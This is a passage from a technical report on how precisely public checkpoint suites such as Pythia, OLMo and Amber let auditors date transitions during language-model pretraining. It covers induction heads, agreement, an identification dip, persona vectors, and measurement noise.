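All three models later recovered to nearly 100%. The 6.9B and 12B models also scored below 50% at step 2,000, with 32.3% and 42.0%. In nine more runs of the 160M model with altered seeds, data order or initial weights, the lowest scores ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. The dip therefore occurs across several runs and model sizes.

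A developer who watched only the usual training metrics would miss the dip. The 160M model's average prediction error on ordinary text fell steadily from step 1,000 to step 10,000, including during the dip. The change is in which of the two names the model ranks higher. A reader of the model's output would seldom see this change, because at the dip's lowest point the most likely next token was neither name on 98.7% of the prompts.

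Dahiya and Blondin trace the dip to two processes that develop at different times. A group of attention heads learns early to copy names that have already appeared, which favors the name that appears twice. Another head later learns to suppress the repeated name. To test this, they copied the suppressing head's weights from the fully trained 160M model into the same model at step 2,000. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%, so this head accounts for a good part of the recovery, but not all of it.

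The released checkpoints are too far apart to date the floor closely. The 160M model scores lowest at step 2,000, and the neighboring checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 3,000, so the true low point could be anywhere between them. Dahiya and Blondin therefore trained a new 160M model, whose prediction error closely tracks the released model's from step 2,000 onward. According to their download page, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026), they saved it every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 steps up to step 3,000 and every 200 steps up to step 10,000.

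In this run, the lowest score came at step 2,850, after about 6 billion tokens. The nearest checkpoints on either side are only 50 steps (0.1 billion tokens) away, but random variation in the scores could make a checkpoint next to the true low point look lowest. The released 160M model's checkpoints are compatible with a low point at step 2,850, but this run doesn't show that the released model reached its low point there. The 850-step difference between the two observed low points could come from checkpoint spacing, differences between the runs, or both.

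The length of the dip is less certain than the date of its lowest point. A version of the test with two-token names gives a lower limit on the length for the released 160M model. The model preferred the right name on 7.5% of prompts at step 2,000 and on 26.7% at step 3,000. If it did not briefly recover between those steps, its dip on this test lasted at least 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens.

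The new run also gives dates for the two internal processes. The copying heads were already reliably harmful at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint that Dahiya and Blondin tested for this, and a group of suppressing heads first helped reliably at step 6,000. Dahiya and Blondin warn against treating these as exact start dates, since the copying could have become harmful well before step 1,800. The 4,200 steps between them, or about 8.8 billion tokens, also don't measure the length of the dip, because accuracy can return to 50% before the suppressing heads' help is large enough to pass a statistical test.

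Two checkpoints can establish little about a dip, as OLMo shows. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 43.7% at step 1,000, after about 4 billion tokens, and 100% at the end of training. From these scores, an auditor could conclude that the model recovered sometime after 4 billion tokens, but not when the dip began, how low it went or how long it lasted. If the model had recovered before step 1,000, the two checkpoints would show no dip.

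### Term frequency and accuracy

The link between term frequency and accuracy in Pythia appears much later than the other transitions. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models do better on questions about numbers or names that occur often in their training text, using arithmetic problems such as "What is 24 times 18?" and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. For each checkpoint, they counted how often the relevant numbers or names had occurred in the text the model had been trained on so far.

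The correlation appears in the larger models after step 65,000, or 136 billion tokens. The researchers tested only a few widely spaced checkpoints, so it is unclear how long the transition took. For multiplication, they also compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers with accuracy on the least frequent tenth, and the gap kept widening over training. If the change began at step 65,000 and was still under way at step 143,000, it lasted at least 78,000 steps, or 164 billion tokens, but the data are also compatible with a fast start followed by slow growth.

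Biderman and colleagues call this a phase change, but there is reason to be careful with that label. A model that gets almost every question wrong can't show a link between frequency and accuracy, even if it has begun to learn the common terms. Smaller models in the suite rarely answered correctly, which may be why they show little correlation. In the larger models, the link may have become visible when overall accuracy rose far enough above zero.

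The other reason is that these tests used the Pythia models trained on text without near-duplicates. That collection contains about 207 billion tokens, so the models began a second pass through it at about step 99,000. Changes after that point could partly reflect repetition. Biderman and colleagues found no sign that the second pass hurt benchmark scores, but that does not rule out an effect on frequent and rare terms.

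### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humor at different points in the training of Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 8B.

To find the vector for evil, the researchers gave the model a description of a character called Alex who wants to cause harm, followed by the start of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbor's wallet. They did the same with a kind version of Alex. Another language model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded those that failed on either. The vector is the difference between the model's average internal activity on the remaining evil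 texts and on the remaining kind ones. They then added this vector to the model's activity while it continued neutral prompts, and measured how much more evil the continuations were.

The first four of the 17 Olmo 3 checkpoints tested were at 4.2 billion, 8.4 billion, 13 billion and 21 billion tokens. The first usable vectors appeared about 0.22% of the way through training, which matches the third checkpoint, at step 3,000 (12.6 billion tokens, rounded up to 13). The evil vector already had its full steering effect at that checkpoint, so the measured change falls between steps 2,000 and 3,000, a gap of 4.2 billion tokens.

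This bracket reliably dates only when the first vector could be extracted. The method needs coherent text from the model, which earlier checkpoints often failed to produce, so the internal direction may have formed before it could be measured. The result of 12.6 billion tokens is therefore an upper bound on when the first vector emerged, although Moskvoretskii and colleagues call it a lower bound. For the same reason, it is unknown how many tokens the underlying change took.

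The traits also emerge at different times. At 21 billion tokens, the evil, sycophantic and impolite vectors all worked fairly well, while the humorous one was much weaker. Humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining, after about 6 trillion tokens. Dating persona vectors to 0.22% of the run is therefore misleading for humor, although it is accurate for the earliest trait.

Apertus's first checkpoint came too late to show the transition. Vectors were already extractable at that checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the run, so the onset and the width of the first appearance are each at most 210 billion tokens. That figure is almost 17 times the date for Olmo 3 in tokens, but the whole difference could be due to when the Apertus team first saved a checkpoint.

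A usable persona vector shows that the model internally distinguishes between, for example, malicious and kind characters, and that someone can use this distinction to change its output. It is not evidence that the model behaves like either character without steering, so an auditor who wanted to date harmful behavior would have to test for that behavior separately.

### The widths compared

The table is sorted by width in tokens, using the highest figure where there is a range. "Before" and "after" are the checkpoints on either side of the change, and a dash marks a missing step count.

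| Change | Model | Before | After | Width in steps | Width in tokens | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing repeated sequences (induction) | Pythia, five sets of checkpoints | step 512 | step 1,000 | at most 488 | at most 1.0B | Upper limit |
| Suppressing head starts to attend to the repeated name | Pythia 160M | step 2,000 | step 3,000 | at most 1,000 | at most 2.1B | Upper limit |
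| Dip in indirect object identification, two-token names | Pythia 160M | start unknown | after step 3,000 | at least 1,000 | at least 2.1B | Lower limit |
| Subject-verb agreement | Pythia 1B | step 64 | step 2,000 | 872 to 1,936 | 1.8B to 4.1B | Yes, to about a factor of two |
| "Evil" vector becomes extractable | Olmo 3 7B | step 2,000 | step 3,000 | at most 1,000 | at most 4.2B | Upper limit, for extraction only |
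| Copying from a list of 50 sequences | 162M Llama design | 10B tokens | 15B tokens | about 10,000 | about 5B | Main surge only |
| Subject-verb agreement, main jump | BLOOM 1B | 550M tokens | 6B tokens | — | at most 5.5B | Upper limit |
| From harmful copying to helpful suppression | Pythia 160M, new run | step 1,800 or earlier | step 6,000 | about 4,200 or more | about 8.8B or more | End only |
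| Subject-verb agreement, all stages | OLMo 1B | before 2B tokens | 33B tokens | — | at most 33B | Upper limit |
| Link between term frequency and accuracy | Pythia, 2.8B and larger | step 65,000 | still growing at step 143,000 | perhaps 78,000 or more | perhaps 164B or more | No |
| Persona vectors become extractable | Apertus 8B | before the first checkpoint | 210B tokens | — | at most 210B | Upper limit |
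| Persona vectors settle into their final direction | Olmo 3 7B | 12.6B tokens | end of pretraining | — | about 6,000B | Yes, as a gradual change |

The order partly reflects how often each project saved checkpoints. Pythia has the shortest entries because it has the most early checkpoints, and the 210 billion tokens listed for Apertus is just the point where its first checkpoint was saved. More frequent checkpoints could sharply lower several of the upper limits.

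The second entry comes from the head that suppresses repeated names in the released 160M model. The head gave the second mention of the repeated name 0.9% of its weight at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. This is one of the largest changes between neighboring Pythia checkpoints in any of these studies, and no released checkpoint shows how it happened.

### Changes without a sharp onset

That head also provides evidence of gradual change. Although its attention switched within 1,000 steps, its effect on the output took much longer to develop. Dahiya and Blondin measured how strongly the head's output pushes against the repeated name:

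| Step | Weight on the second mention | Push on the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.59 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.22 |

At step 3,000, the head was already attending to the right position, but its effect on the output was only about a fifth of its final strength. An auditor could reasonably say the transition took under 1,000 steps or many thousands, depending on which of these two measures they used.

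Persona vectors change slowly after they first become usable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each Olmo 3 vector and its counterpart from the end of pretraining. This measure is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The earliest vectors scored about 0.3, and the figure rose steadily over the rest of the run. The vectors moved most in early training and progressively less after that, with no single step at which they took their final form. Their content also shifted. Early in the evil vector's development, for instance, cruelty for pleasure became more common in the texts used to extract it.

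Internal change can also continue after a test score has leveled off. In the OLMo model that Bayazit and colleagues studied, agreement accuracy mostly stopped improving after 33 billion tokens, but activity in its middle layer on the same sentences kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens. Similarly, Lv and colleagues found that the induction heads involved in copying formed in the shallow layers of one of their models before the deeper ones, so they had no single formation date.

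The strongest evidence that the same tendency can be slow in one model and fast in another comes from two small models with the GPT-2 design that Dahiya and Blondin trained on ordinary web text. They tested one at 65 checkpoints over 200,000 steps and the other at 46 checkpoints over 105,000 steps. Like Pythia, both came to favor the repeated name slightly, but over a much longer period. The first model's preference peaked at step 25,000 and had only weakly reversed by step 200,000. The second still favored the repeated name when training ended. Neither showed the strong recovery that Pythia makes within its first few thousand steps.

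The amount of relevant text may be part of the reason. In another experiment, the same researchers mixed sentences from the naming task into the training text of small models. When these made up 5% or 15% of the sequences, accuracy dipped below 50% and then recovered. At 30%, the models were already above 50% at the first test after training began, so either there was no dip or it ended before that test. With none of these sentences, the models stayed below 50%.

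A smooth curve is weaker evidence of gradual change when the test combines many different tasks. If a model learns twenty kinds of agreement abruptly but at different times, its average score will rise gradually. The bend in Pythia's agreement curve at 1 billion tokens suggests that this is happening to some extent. Kangaslahti and colleagues, cited by Bayazit and colleagues, look for these hidden transitions by grouping examples whose prediction errors change together during training.

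Before concluding that a behavior has no sharp onset, an auditor can score each part of the test separately. This works only if a checkpoint falls between the changes in the different parts. If a Pythia model learned one kind of agreement at step 1,100 and another at step 1,900, both would first appear in the step 2,000 checkpoint.

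## How closely can each suite date those transitions?

With Pythia, an auditor can place most early transitions between two nearby checkpoints but can seldom tell how long they took. With OLMo or LLM360's Amber, the auditor misses the start of most early transitions because the first trained checkpoint is usually saved after 3.5 to 4.2 billion tokens. The suites differ much less later in training, when Pythia, Amber and most OLMo models have a checkpoint every 2 to 4 billion tokens.

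The table compares the main transitions with the checkpoint schedules. The OLMo column assumes a checkpoint every 4.2 billion tokens, as in Olmo 3 7B, unless it names another model. An asterisk marks a projection from another model's timing. "Missed" means the change is probably over by the first trained checkpoint, so the auditor learns only the latest date by which it could have happened.

| Transition | Pythia | OLMo | Amber (LLM360) |
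|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing repeated sequences (induction) | 1.1B to 2.1B: onset only | by 4.2B*: missed | by 3.5B*: missed |
| Subject-verb agreement | starts at 0.13B to 0.27B, ends at 2.1B to 4.2B: width measured, to about a factor of two | starts before 2B (1B model): start missed | starts before 3.5B*: start missed |
| Dip in indirect object identification | lowest at 2.1B to 6.3B (160M model): low point only | below 50% by 4.2B (1B model): start missed | lowest by 7.0B*: start missed |
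| Suppressing head starts to attend to the repeated name | 4.2B to 6.3B (160M model): onset only | 4.2B to 8.4B*: onset only | 3.5B to 7.0B*: onset only |
| "Evil" vector becomes extractable | within a 2.1B gap*: onset only | 8.4B to 12.6B: onset only | within a 3.5B gap*: onset only |
| Copying from a list of 50 sequences | within 1,000 steps*: width measured | within 1,000 steps*: width measured | within 762 steps*: width measured |
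| Link between term frequency and accuracy | 136B to 138B if the next checkpoint shows it: onset only | 134B to 138B*: onset only | within a 3.5B gap*: onset only |

The projections assume that each transition comes after the same number of tokens in every suite, except for copying from a list, whose timing depended on the number of training steps in Lv and colleagues' runs. Its main surge lasts about 10,000 steps, long enough to measure with any of these schedules. OLMo and Amber use batches about twice as large as Pythia's, so if other transitions also depend on steps, they would come after about twice as many tokens in those suites. That would move some early changes past the first checkpoint and make them easier to date.

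Some models in the same families, such as OLMo 2 1B and the released version of K2-65B, have much wider gaps between checkpoints than those used in the table.

### Induction heads and the first checkpoint

In Pythia, the ability to continue repeated sequences appears between steps 512 and 1,000. An auditor looking for a cause in the training text would have to search 488 batches, or about half a million sequences. Without Pythia's early checkpoints, the search would have to start at step 0.

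Aoyama and colleagues needed public models with checkpoints from before and after induction heads form, and they judged Pythia to be the only available family that starts early enough. They gave OLMo as an example of a family that starts too late, since its first trained checkpoint comes at 4 billion tokens, likely after the heads have formed. Aoyama and Wilcox had left out BLOOM for the same reason.

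A formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to 35 models supports this judgment. It predicts the step *U* at which the prefix-matching score begins to rise:

*U* = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

*B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* is the number of tokens in each sequence. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives an onset at about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. For Amber, with 2,240 sequences of the same length, it gives about step 290, or 1.3 billion tokens. OLMo's batches of 4.2 million tokens could be 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens or 1,024 sequences of 4,096, but the predicted onset is between steps 250 and 300 either way. All of these predicted onsets come well before Amber's first checkpoint (about step 760) and OLMo's usual first checkpoint (step 1,000).

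The formula typically explained 80% to 90% of the variation in onset among models left out of the fit. The prediction for Pythia is not independent evidence, because six of the 35 models were Pythia models. The predictions for OLMo and Amber are extrapolations, because the largest batches in the fit were Pythia's. Amber also has less margin than OLMo. If its heads took as many steps to form as Pythia's may have, its first checkpoint could fall in the last part of the change.

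The predicted step of 390 for Pythia is earlier than the bracket of 512 to 1,000 because it dates a change in the model's attention, while the bracket dates a change in its output. In a sample model that Aoyama and colleagues trained, accuracy on repeated sequences rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score. Howe's tests of Pythia fit this order.

The judgment against OLMo was about its first release, and OLMo 2 7B may be an exception. The revisions Neelectric listed for that model include steps 150 and 600, and the formula predicts an onset between them. If tests showed no induction heads at step 150 and fully formed ones at step 600, the bracket would be 450 steps long. That is slightly shorter than Pythia's in steps, but it covers 1.9 billion tokens rather than 1.0 billion. Ai2's rerun of OLMo 2 1B is less useful because its first trained checkpoint is at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion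 tokens, and the formula predicts an onset before step 400.

### The identification dip between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart

The temporary preference for the repeated name is easy to detect in Pythia but hard to date. The bracket around the low point is 2,000 steps long for the 160M model and 1,488 steps long for the 1B model, where it runs from step 512 to step 2,000. The 1B bracket is shorter only because it starts at an early checkpoint.

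Dahiya and Blondin list checkpoint spacing as a limitation of their study because it restricts how precisely they can say when an internal process emerges or changes its role. In both the 160M and 410M models, the head that later suppresses the repeated name becomes active between steps 2,000 and 3,000. In the 410M model, the head's attention to the second mention rises from 6% to 72% over that interval. An auditor can tell that both models changed in the same interval, but not which changed first.

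The densely saved 160M run narrows the interval around the low point to 100 steps, but only for that run. According to Dahiya and Blondin's download page, its prediction error differed from the released model's by 0.287 at step 1,000, just before the dip, and by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onward. For comparison, the released model's error on a sample of training text fell by 0.594 between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The two runs were therefore at noticeably different stages at step 1,000.

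In the 1B OLMo model, the dip is already under way at the first trained checkpoint, so an auditor could not date its start. The auditor could use the later checkpoints to date the recovery to within one checkpoint interval.

Bayazit and colleagues used an OLMo 1B checkpoint taken after 2 billion training tokens, but Dahiya and Blondin's earliest was taken after 4 billion. The two teams probably used releases of the model with different batch sizes. An auditor would have to name the release, because the same behavior could otherwise appear to have two earliest dates.

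### A change at step 65,000

Late in training, Pythia's schedule allows much more precise dating relative to the number of steps already completed. If a behavior is absent at step 65,000 and present at step 66,000, the bracket is 1,000 steps long, or 1.5% of the training before it. The saved checkpoints would allow this precision for the link between term frequency and accuracy, but Biderman and colleagues tested too few of them to achieve it.

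A binary search of Pythia's 78 checkpoints after step 65,000 would close that gap with about seven tests per model. An auditor who suspected that the correlation appeared and disappeared would have to test all 78.

At about 136 billion tokens, the gap between checkpoints is 2.6% of the training completed for Amber, usually 3.1% for OLMo, and 8% to 9% for K2-65B's released checkpoints. For OLMo 2 1B, it would be 15% if the early spacing continues. The suites differ far more at the start of training.

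A narrow interval in percentage terms can still contain a lot of text. The interval from step 65,000 to step 66,000 covers 1,024,000 sequences, about twice as many as the interval in which induction appears. The percentage helps describe how far training had progressed when a behavior appeared, but an auditor tracing the behavior to particular documents needs the interval's absolute size.

### Pythia's weak spot

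Pythia's checkpoints are least helpful between step 512 and the first few thousand steps. The doubling has ended by then, or nearly so, and the fixed interval of 1,000 steps is still a large fraction of all the training so far:

| Gap between checkpoints | Length in steps | Length relative to training already done |
|---|---|---|
| 256 to 512 | 256 | 100% |
| 512 to 1,000 | 488 | 95% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
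| 2,000 to 3,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 to 6,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 20,000 to 21,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 65,000 to 66,000 | 1,000 | 1.5% |

Before step 512, the gaps are long relative to the training already done, but none exceeds 256 steps, so there is a fair chance that a checkpoint falls within even a fast transition. After about step 10,000, the gaps are long in steps but add less than 10% to the training already done. Between those points, the gaps are long by both measures. Continuing to double the interval would not have helped, since the next checkpoints would have been near steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. Dating transitions in this range more precisely would require extra checkpoints between the existing ones.

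Many of the known transitions fall in this weak spot. Induction appears there, agreement accuracy levels off, and the identification dip reaches its lowest point. Dahiya and Blondin found another dip there in a test of factual recall. The prompt gives the capitals of two countries and then asks for the first one again, and the score compares the right capital with the other one. Accuracy was 56.7% at step 512, 8.3% at step 3,000 and 91.7% at the end of training. An auditor who tested only the first and last of these checkpoints would see what looked like ordinary improvement and miss the drop between them.

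A third test has an ambiguous result. Given "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", a model should favor endings above 23. At step 1,000, the 160M and 1B models did so on only 32.0% and 26.7% of prompts, where chance is 50%, but the 410M model did so on 55.3%. One checkpoint isn't enough to tell whether the 410M model never dipped on this test, dipped and recovered before step 1,000, or dipped later.

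Wide gaps also make it hard to establish the order of two events. Aoyama and Wilcox found that the word probabilities of Pythia models get better at predicting how long people take to read each word until about 2 billion tokens of training, then get worse. They argue that this turning point is linked to the formation of specialized attention heads, including induction heads.

In Pythia, both events are dated to the checkpoint at step 1,000. The heads pass the threshold somewhere between steps 512 and 1,000, while the true peak in the match could be anywhere between steps 512 and 2,000, so the peak could have come before or after the heads formed. The argument depends on other evidence from Aoyama and Wilcox, who also trained small models with different batch sizes and found that the two events mostly moved together. They also found that discouraging the heads from forming reduced the later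 decline.

### Behaviors that come and go

A behavior that appears and then disappears is the hardest kind to date, because the auditor will see no sign of it if it starts and ends between two checkpoints. A lasting behavior that arises between checkpoints shows up in every later one.

Suppose that checkpoints are evenly spaced with a gap of *D*, and that a behavior lasts for a shorter time *w*. A checkpoint catches it only if the behavior began within the period *w* before that checkpoint. If the start is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, then

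chance of catching the behavior = *w* / *D*

A behavior that lasts 200 steps has a 20% chance of appearing in at least one of Pythia's evenly spaced checkpoints. If the behavior's duration *w* is at least as long as the checkpoint spacing *D*, at least one checkpoint will fall within it. The next table applies this to episodes of 0.5 billion and 2.1 billion tokens. The 160M Pythia model's dip on two-token names lasted at least 2.1 billion tokens.

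| Model | Gap | Chance of catching 0.5B tokens | Chance of catching 2.1B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, after step 1,000 | 2.1B | 24% | 100% |
| Amber | 3.5B | 14% | 60% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.2B | 12% | 50% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 8.4B | 6% | 25% |
| K2-65B, released checkpoints, if evenly spaced | 11B to 12B | about 4% | about 18% |
| OLMo 2 1B, at its early spacing | 21B | 2% | 10% |

These figures apply to episodes after the first trained checkpoint, because an episode that ends before it can't be caught. They also assume that the auditor tests every saved checkpoint. Testing only every tenth evenly spaced Pythia checkpoint widens the gap to 10,000 steps and reduces the chance of catching a 200-step episode from 20% to 2%.

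A behavior that shows up at one checkpoint but at neither neighbor may be hard to interpret. It could have lasted for any time up to 2*D*, which is 2,000 steps for Pythia, or it could be a fluke of the test. Seeing it again at the next checkpoint would be evidence against a fluke, but an episode shorter than *D* can never appear at two checkpoints. An episode of length *w* between *D* and 2*D* has a *w*/*D* − 1 chance of appearing at two consecutive checkpoints, so a behavior lasting 1,500 steps in Pythia would do so only half the time.

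If a reliable test finds nothing at any of Pythia's evenly spaced checkpoints, the auditor can rule out a continuous episode of 1,000 steps or more, but not several shorter ones. A 200-step episode has an 80% chance of falling between checkpoints, so the chance of missing all of five such episodes at unrelated times is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%.

### What an auditor could certify

An auditor could use Pythia to certify that a lasting behavior was absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, and to identify the exact batches in between. After step 1,000, those batches cover at most 2.1 billion tokens. The auditor could also certify the order of two changes that fall in different gaps between checkpoints. But the auditor could only show that a change happened within 1,000 steps, or within 488 for induction, and not whether it took several hundred updates or only a few.

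Most OLMo models allow similar claims after the first 1,000 steps, with brackets of 4.2 billion tokens for the 7B models and 8.4 billion for Olmo 3 32B. The auditor should list the available checkpoints before promising this precision. The code repository, AI2's *OLMo*, describes the OLMo 2 checkpoints as available at least every 1,000 steps, but the 7B model's list has apparent gaps and the 1B model's early checkpoints are more widely spaced.

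If a behavior is already present at OLMo's step 1,000, the auditor could tell only that it appeared within the first 4.2 billion tokens. That range is too wide to support a comparison with Pythia. If induction appeared by 4.2 billion tokens in an OLMo model and between 1.1 and 2.1 billion in a Pythia model, either model could have acquired it first.

An auditor could use Amber to date any transition after the first checkpoint to within 3.5 billion tokens, and could also provide the matching data file. The first file covers the whole period in which induction probably appears and agreement begins to improve, so tracing a behavior to that file does little to narrow down when it arose.

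If K2-65B's released checkpoints are evenly spaced, an outside auditor could certify that a transition happened within a window 11 billion to 12 billion tokens wide. K2-V2's spacing is unconfirmed, so the auditor could certify what a particular released checkpoint does but could not promise how precisely a transition can be dated.

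## How much do the choice of test and random noise widen the bracket?

With a short test, random noise can widen a bracket more than checkpoint spacing does. Suppose a model's accuracy rises by 5 percentage points every 1,000 steps. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a 100-question test dates the crossing of a 30% threshold to within about 4,600 steps on average. Saving ten times as many checkpoints narrows that only to about 3,700 steps. The choice of measure can also move the date by thousands of steps, even when every score is exact.

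### Sampling error

A test contains only some of the questions an auditor could have asked, and a different selection would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a model with true accuracy *p* on a test of *n* independent questions,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model's true accuracy is 10%, its score on a 100-question test has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so about 95% of such tests would give a score between 4% and 16%. A model with a true accuracy of 5% would often score in the same range.

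To separate 5% from 10% reliably, the auditor needs a longer test. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the difference has to be about 2.8 times its own standard error. This gives

*n* = 2.8² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430 questions per checkpoint

Fewer questions may be enough if both checkpoints answer the same ones. In the best case, where the later checkpoint still gets right everything the earlier one did, about 150 would be enough. Telling a score of 5% from one of 6% would take about 8,100 questions if each checkpoint answered different ones. Checkpoints that are closer together have more similar scores, and halving the difference in scores roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

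In the example of the 30% threshold, the standard error on 100 questions is 4.6 points. A checkpoint is clearly above or below the threshold only if its score is at least 9 points away. Since accuracy rises by 5 points per 1,000 steps, there is a stretch of about 3,600 steps in which every checkpoint is unclear. The bracket has to reach past both ends of this stretch to the nearest clear checkpoints, which adds one checkpoint gap on average:

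| Questions | Unclear stretch | Average bracket, checkpoints every 1,000 steps | Average bracket, checkpoints every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,600 steps | 4,600 steps | 3,700 steps |
| 400 | 1,800 steps | 2,800 steps | 1,900 steps |
| 2,500 | 700 steps | 1,700 steps | 800 steps |
| 10,000 | 360 steps | 1,360 steps | 460 steps |

These figures treat each score as equal to the true accuracy, so real brackets would vary around them. With 100 questions and checkpoints every 1,000 steps, three or four neighboring checkpoints are statistically indistinguishable from the threshold. If a model jumps from 0% to 60% within ten steps, its accuracy is near the threshold so briefly that closer checkpoints keep narrowing the bracket.

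Scores on the same questions also vary from one checkpoint to the next because the weights keep changing. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of 1-billion-weight models on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a 1.7-point range in the last 30 checkpoints. A score that varies this much while rising by only 0.1 points per checkpoint could first cross a threshold anywhere within about 17 checkpoints.

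Heineman and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging the results of several checkpoints, which made comparisons between models more reliable. Averaging works well for slow changes but would make a fast one harder to date precisely.

### How the measure moves the date

A behavior can have several dates in the same run because different measures respond at different times. Aoyama and colleagues tracked induction with several measures, including the prefix-matching score, accuracy at recalling the next token of a repeated sequence, and the average rank of that token among the model's predictions. Recall accuracy improved later than the other two. It counts a prediction as correct only when the model ranks the right token first, so that token can move from last place to second in a vocabulary of 50,257 without changing the accuracy.

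The size of this lag depends on the training settings. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a separate formula for the onset in each measure, and these formulas give the following predictions:

| Measure | Batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens | Pythia's batches |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the right token | step 3,400 | step 320 |
| Prefix-matching score | step 2,900 | step 410 |
| Recall accuracy | step 9,200 | step 450 |

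With the small batches, recall accuracy starts to rise about three times as late as the prefix-matching score. With Pythia's batches, all three onsets fall between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, and the differences are too small to be reliable. Rounding the coefficients gives step 390 instead of 410 for Pythia's prefix-matching score. In a model trained with batches of 512 sequences, accuracy wrongly suggested that the model never learned the task, although the average rank improved abruptly.

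Measuring accuracy can also make a gradual change look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this about apparent jumps in ability, as Hong and Hong (2025) summarize in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model's accuracy per token rises from 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 11% to 60%.

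Some jumps remain when the measure is continuous. Baherwani and colleagues found that the probability Pythia models assigned to the correct token also rose abruptly between neighboring checkpoints.

The results also depended on the prompt. All ten of the 410-million-weight models solved the single copying prompt used in the main experiment, but only seven solved every prompt in a larger set. Those seven often learned different prompts at different steps. The attention heads that mattered most for each prompt overlapped by 23%, compared with 5% expected by chance, so the models seem to apply much of the same mechanism to different prompts at different times. An auditor should therefore publish the exact prompts along with the date.

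A measure can also be too broad to show a transition. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare and found a shift in the words it produced that was not apparent in its average prediction error.

### Preset thresholds

The simplest way to date an onset is to set a passing score in advance, test the checkpoints in order, and use the first checkpoint that passes as the later end of the bracket.

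Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, applied this method to Ai2's rerun of OLMo 2 1B, which has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The test used simple classifiers to distinguish morally better sentences from worse ones based on the model's internal activity. In one set of 200 sentence pairs, the two sentences differed only in context, such as lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him. The onset was the first checkpoint at which the classifiers averaged 70% accuracy across the model's layers.

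Four random divisions of these pairs into training and test sets gave onsets of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps for the same model and checkpoints. Each test set had only 40 pairs, and accuracy leveled off at about 77%, so a shift of a few points near the threshold could move the crossing by thousands of steps. A threshold of 80% would have given no onset. On another test of the same ability, which used a kind of sentence missing from the classifier's training set, accuracy passed 70% by step 3,000.

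When no checkpoint falls inside the transition, a threshold can look more reliable than it is. On sentences that differed in a single loaded word, such as "betrayed" and "greeted", Reblitz-Richardson measured 59% at step 0 and 76% at step 1,000. Thresholds of 60%, 65% and 70% would all give step 1,000 as the onset only because it is the first trained checkpoint, and the true crossings could be hundreds of steps apart.

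### Fitted lines

Aoyama and colleagues dated induction by fitting three connected straight lines to the prefix-matching score, one each for the flat start, the rise and the final plateau. They chose the two points where the lines meet, called knots, to give the closest fit, and took the first knot as the onset. This method uses many checkpoints, so a single odd score affects the estimated onset less, and it doesn't need a threshold.

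A piecewise-linear fit needs at least two checkpoints inside the rise to locate its knots. Suppose a score is 0 up to step 512 and 1 from step 1,000 onward, with no checkpoints between. Lines with knots at steps 512 and 1,000 fit perfectly, but so do lines with knots at steps 700 and 710. The software will still report a single step, which looks more precise than the bracket but contains no more information. With one checkpoint inside the rise, many lines still fit.

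The transition is harder to date in Pythia models than in the ones Aoyama and colleagues trained, because Pythia's only checkpoints near the predicted onset are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000.

### Change-point detection

Change-point methods look for the place where a series of scores divides most clearly into "before" and "after". Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, used a simple version called CUSUM:

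1. Put the checkpoints in order.
2. For every possible split, calculate the average score before it and the average score after it.
3. Choose the split with the largest difference between the two averages.

They trained a small model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 kinds of grammar from BLiMP at unevenly spaced checkpoints between steps 100 and 30,800. They measured how much better the model predicted the correct sentences than the incorrect ones. They also ran ruptures, a software package that can detect changes in both the average and the spread of scores.

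The two methods often disagreed. For the nine kinds of grammar that the model got right only late in training, the average date was step 20,367 with CUSUM and step 6,994 with ruptures. For one kind of subject-verb agreement, the dates were steps 24,000 and 4,900, a gap of 62% of the run.

Gradual change may explain part of the disagreement, because this version of CUSUM can't date a steady rise. If six checkpoints score 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the average scores before and after the split differ by exactly 30 wherever the split falls, so even slight noise can determine the date. The method also counts each checkpoint equally, however many training steps separate it from the next, so saving more checkpoints early in the run could change the date without changing the model.

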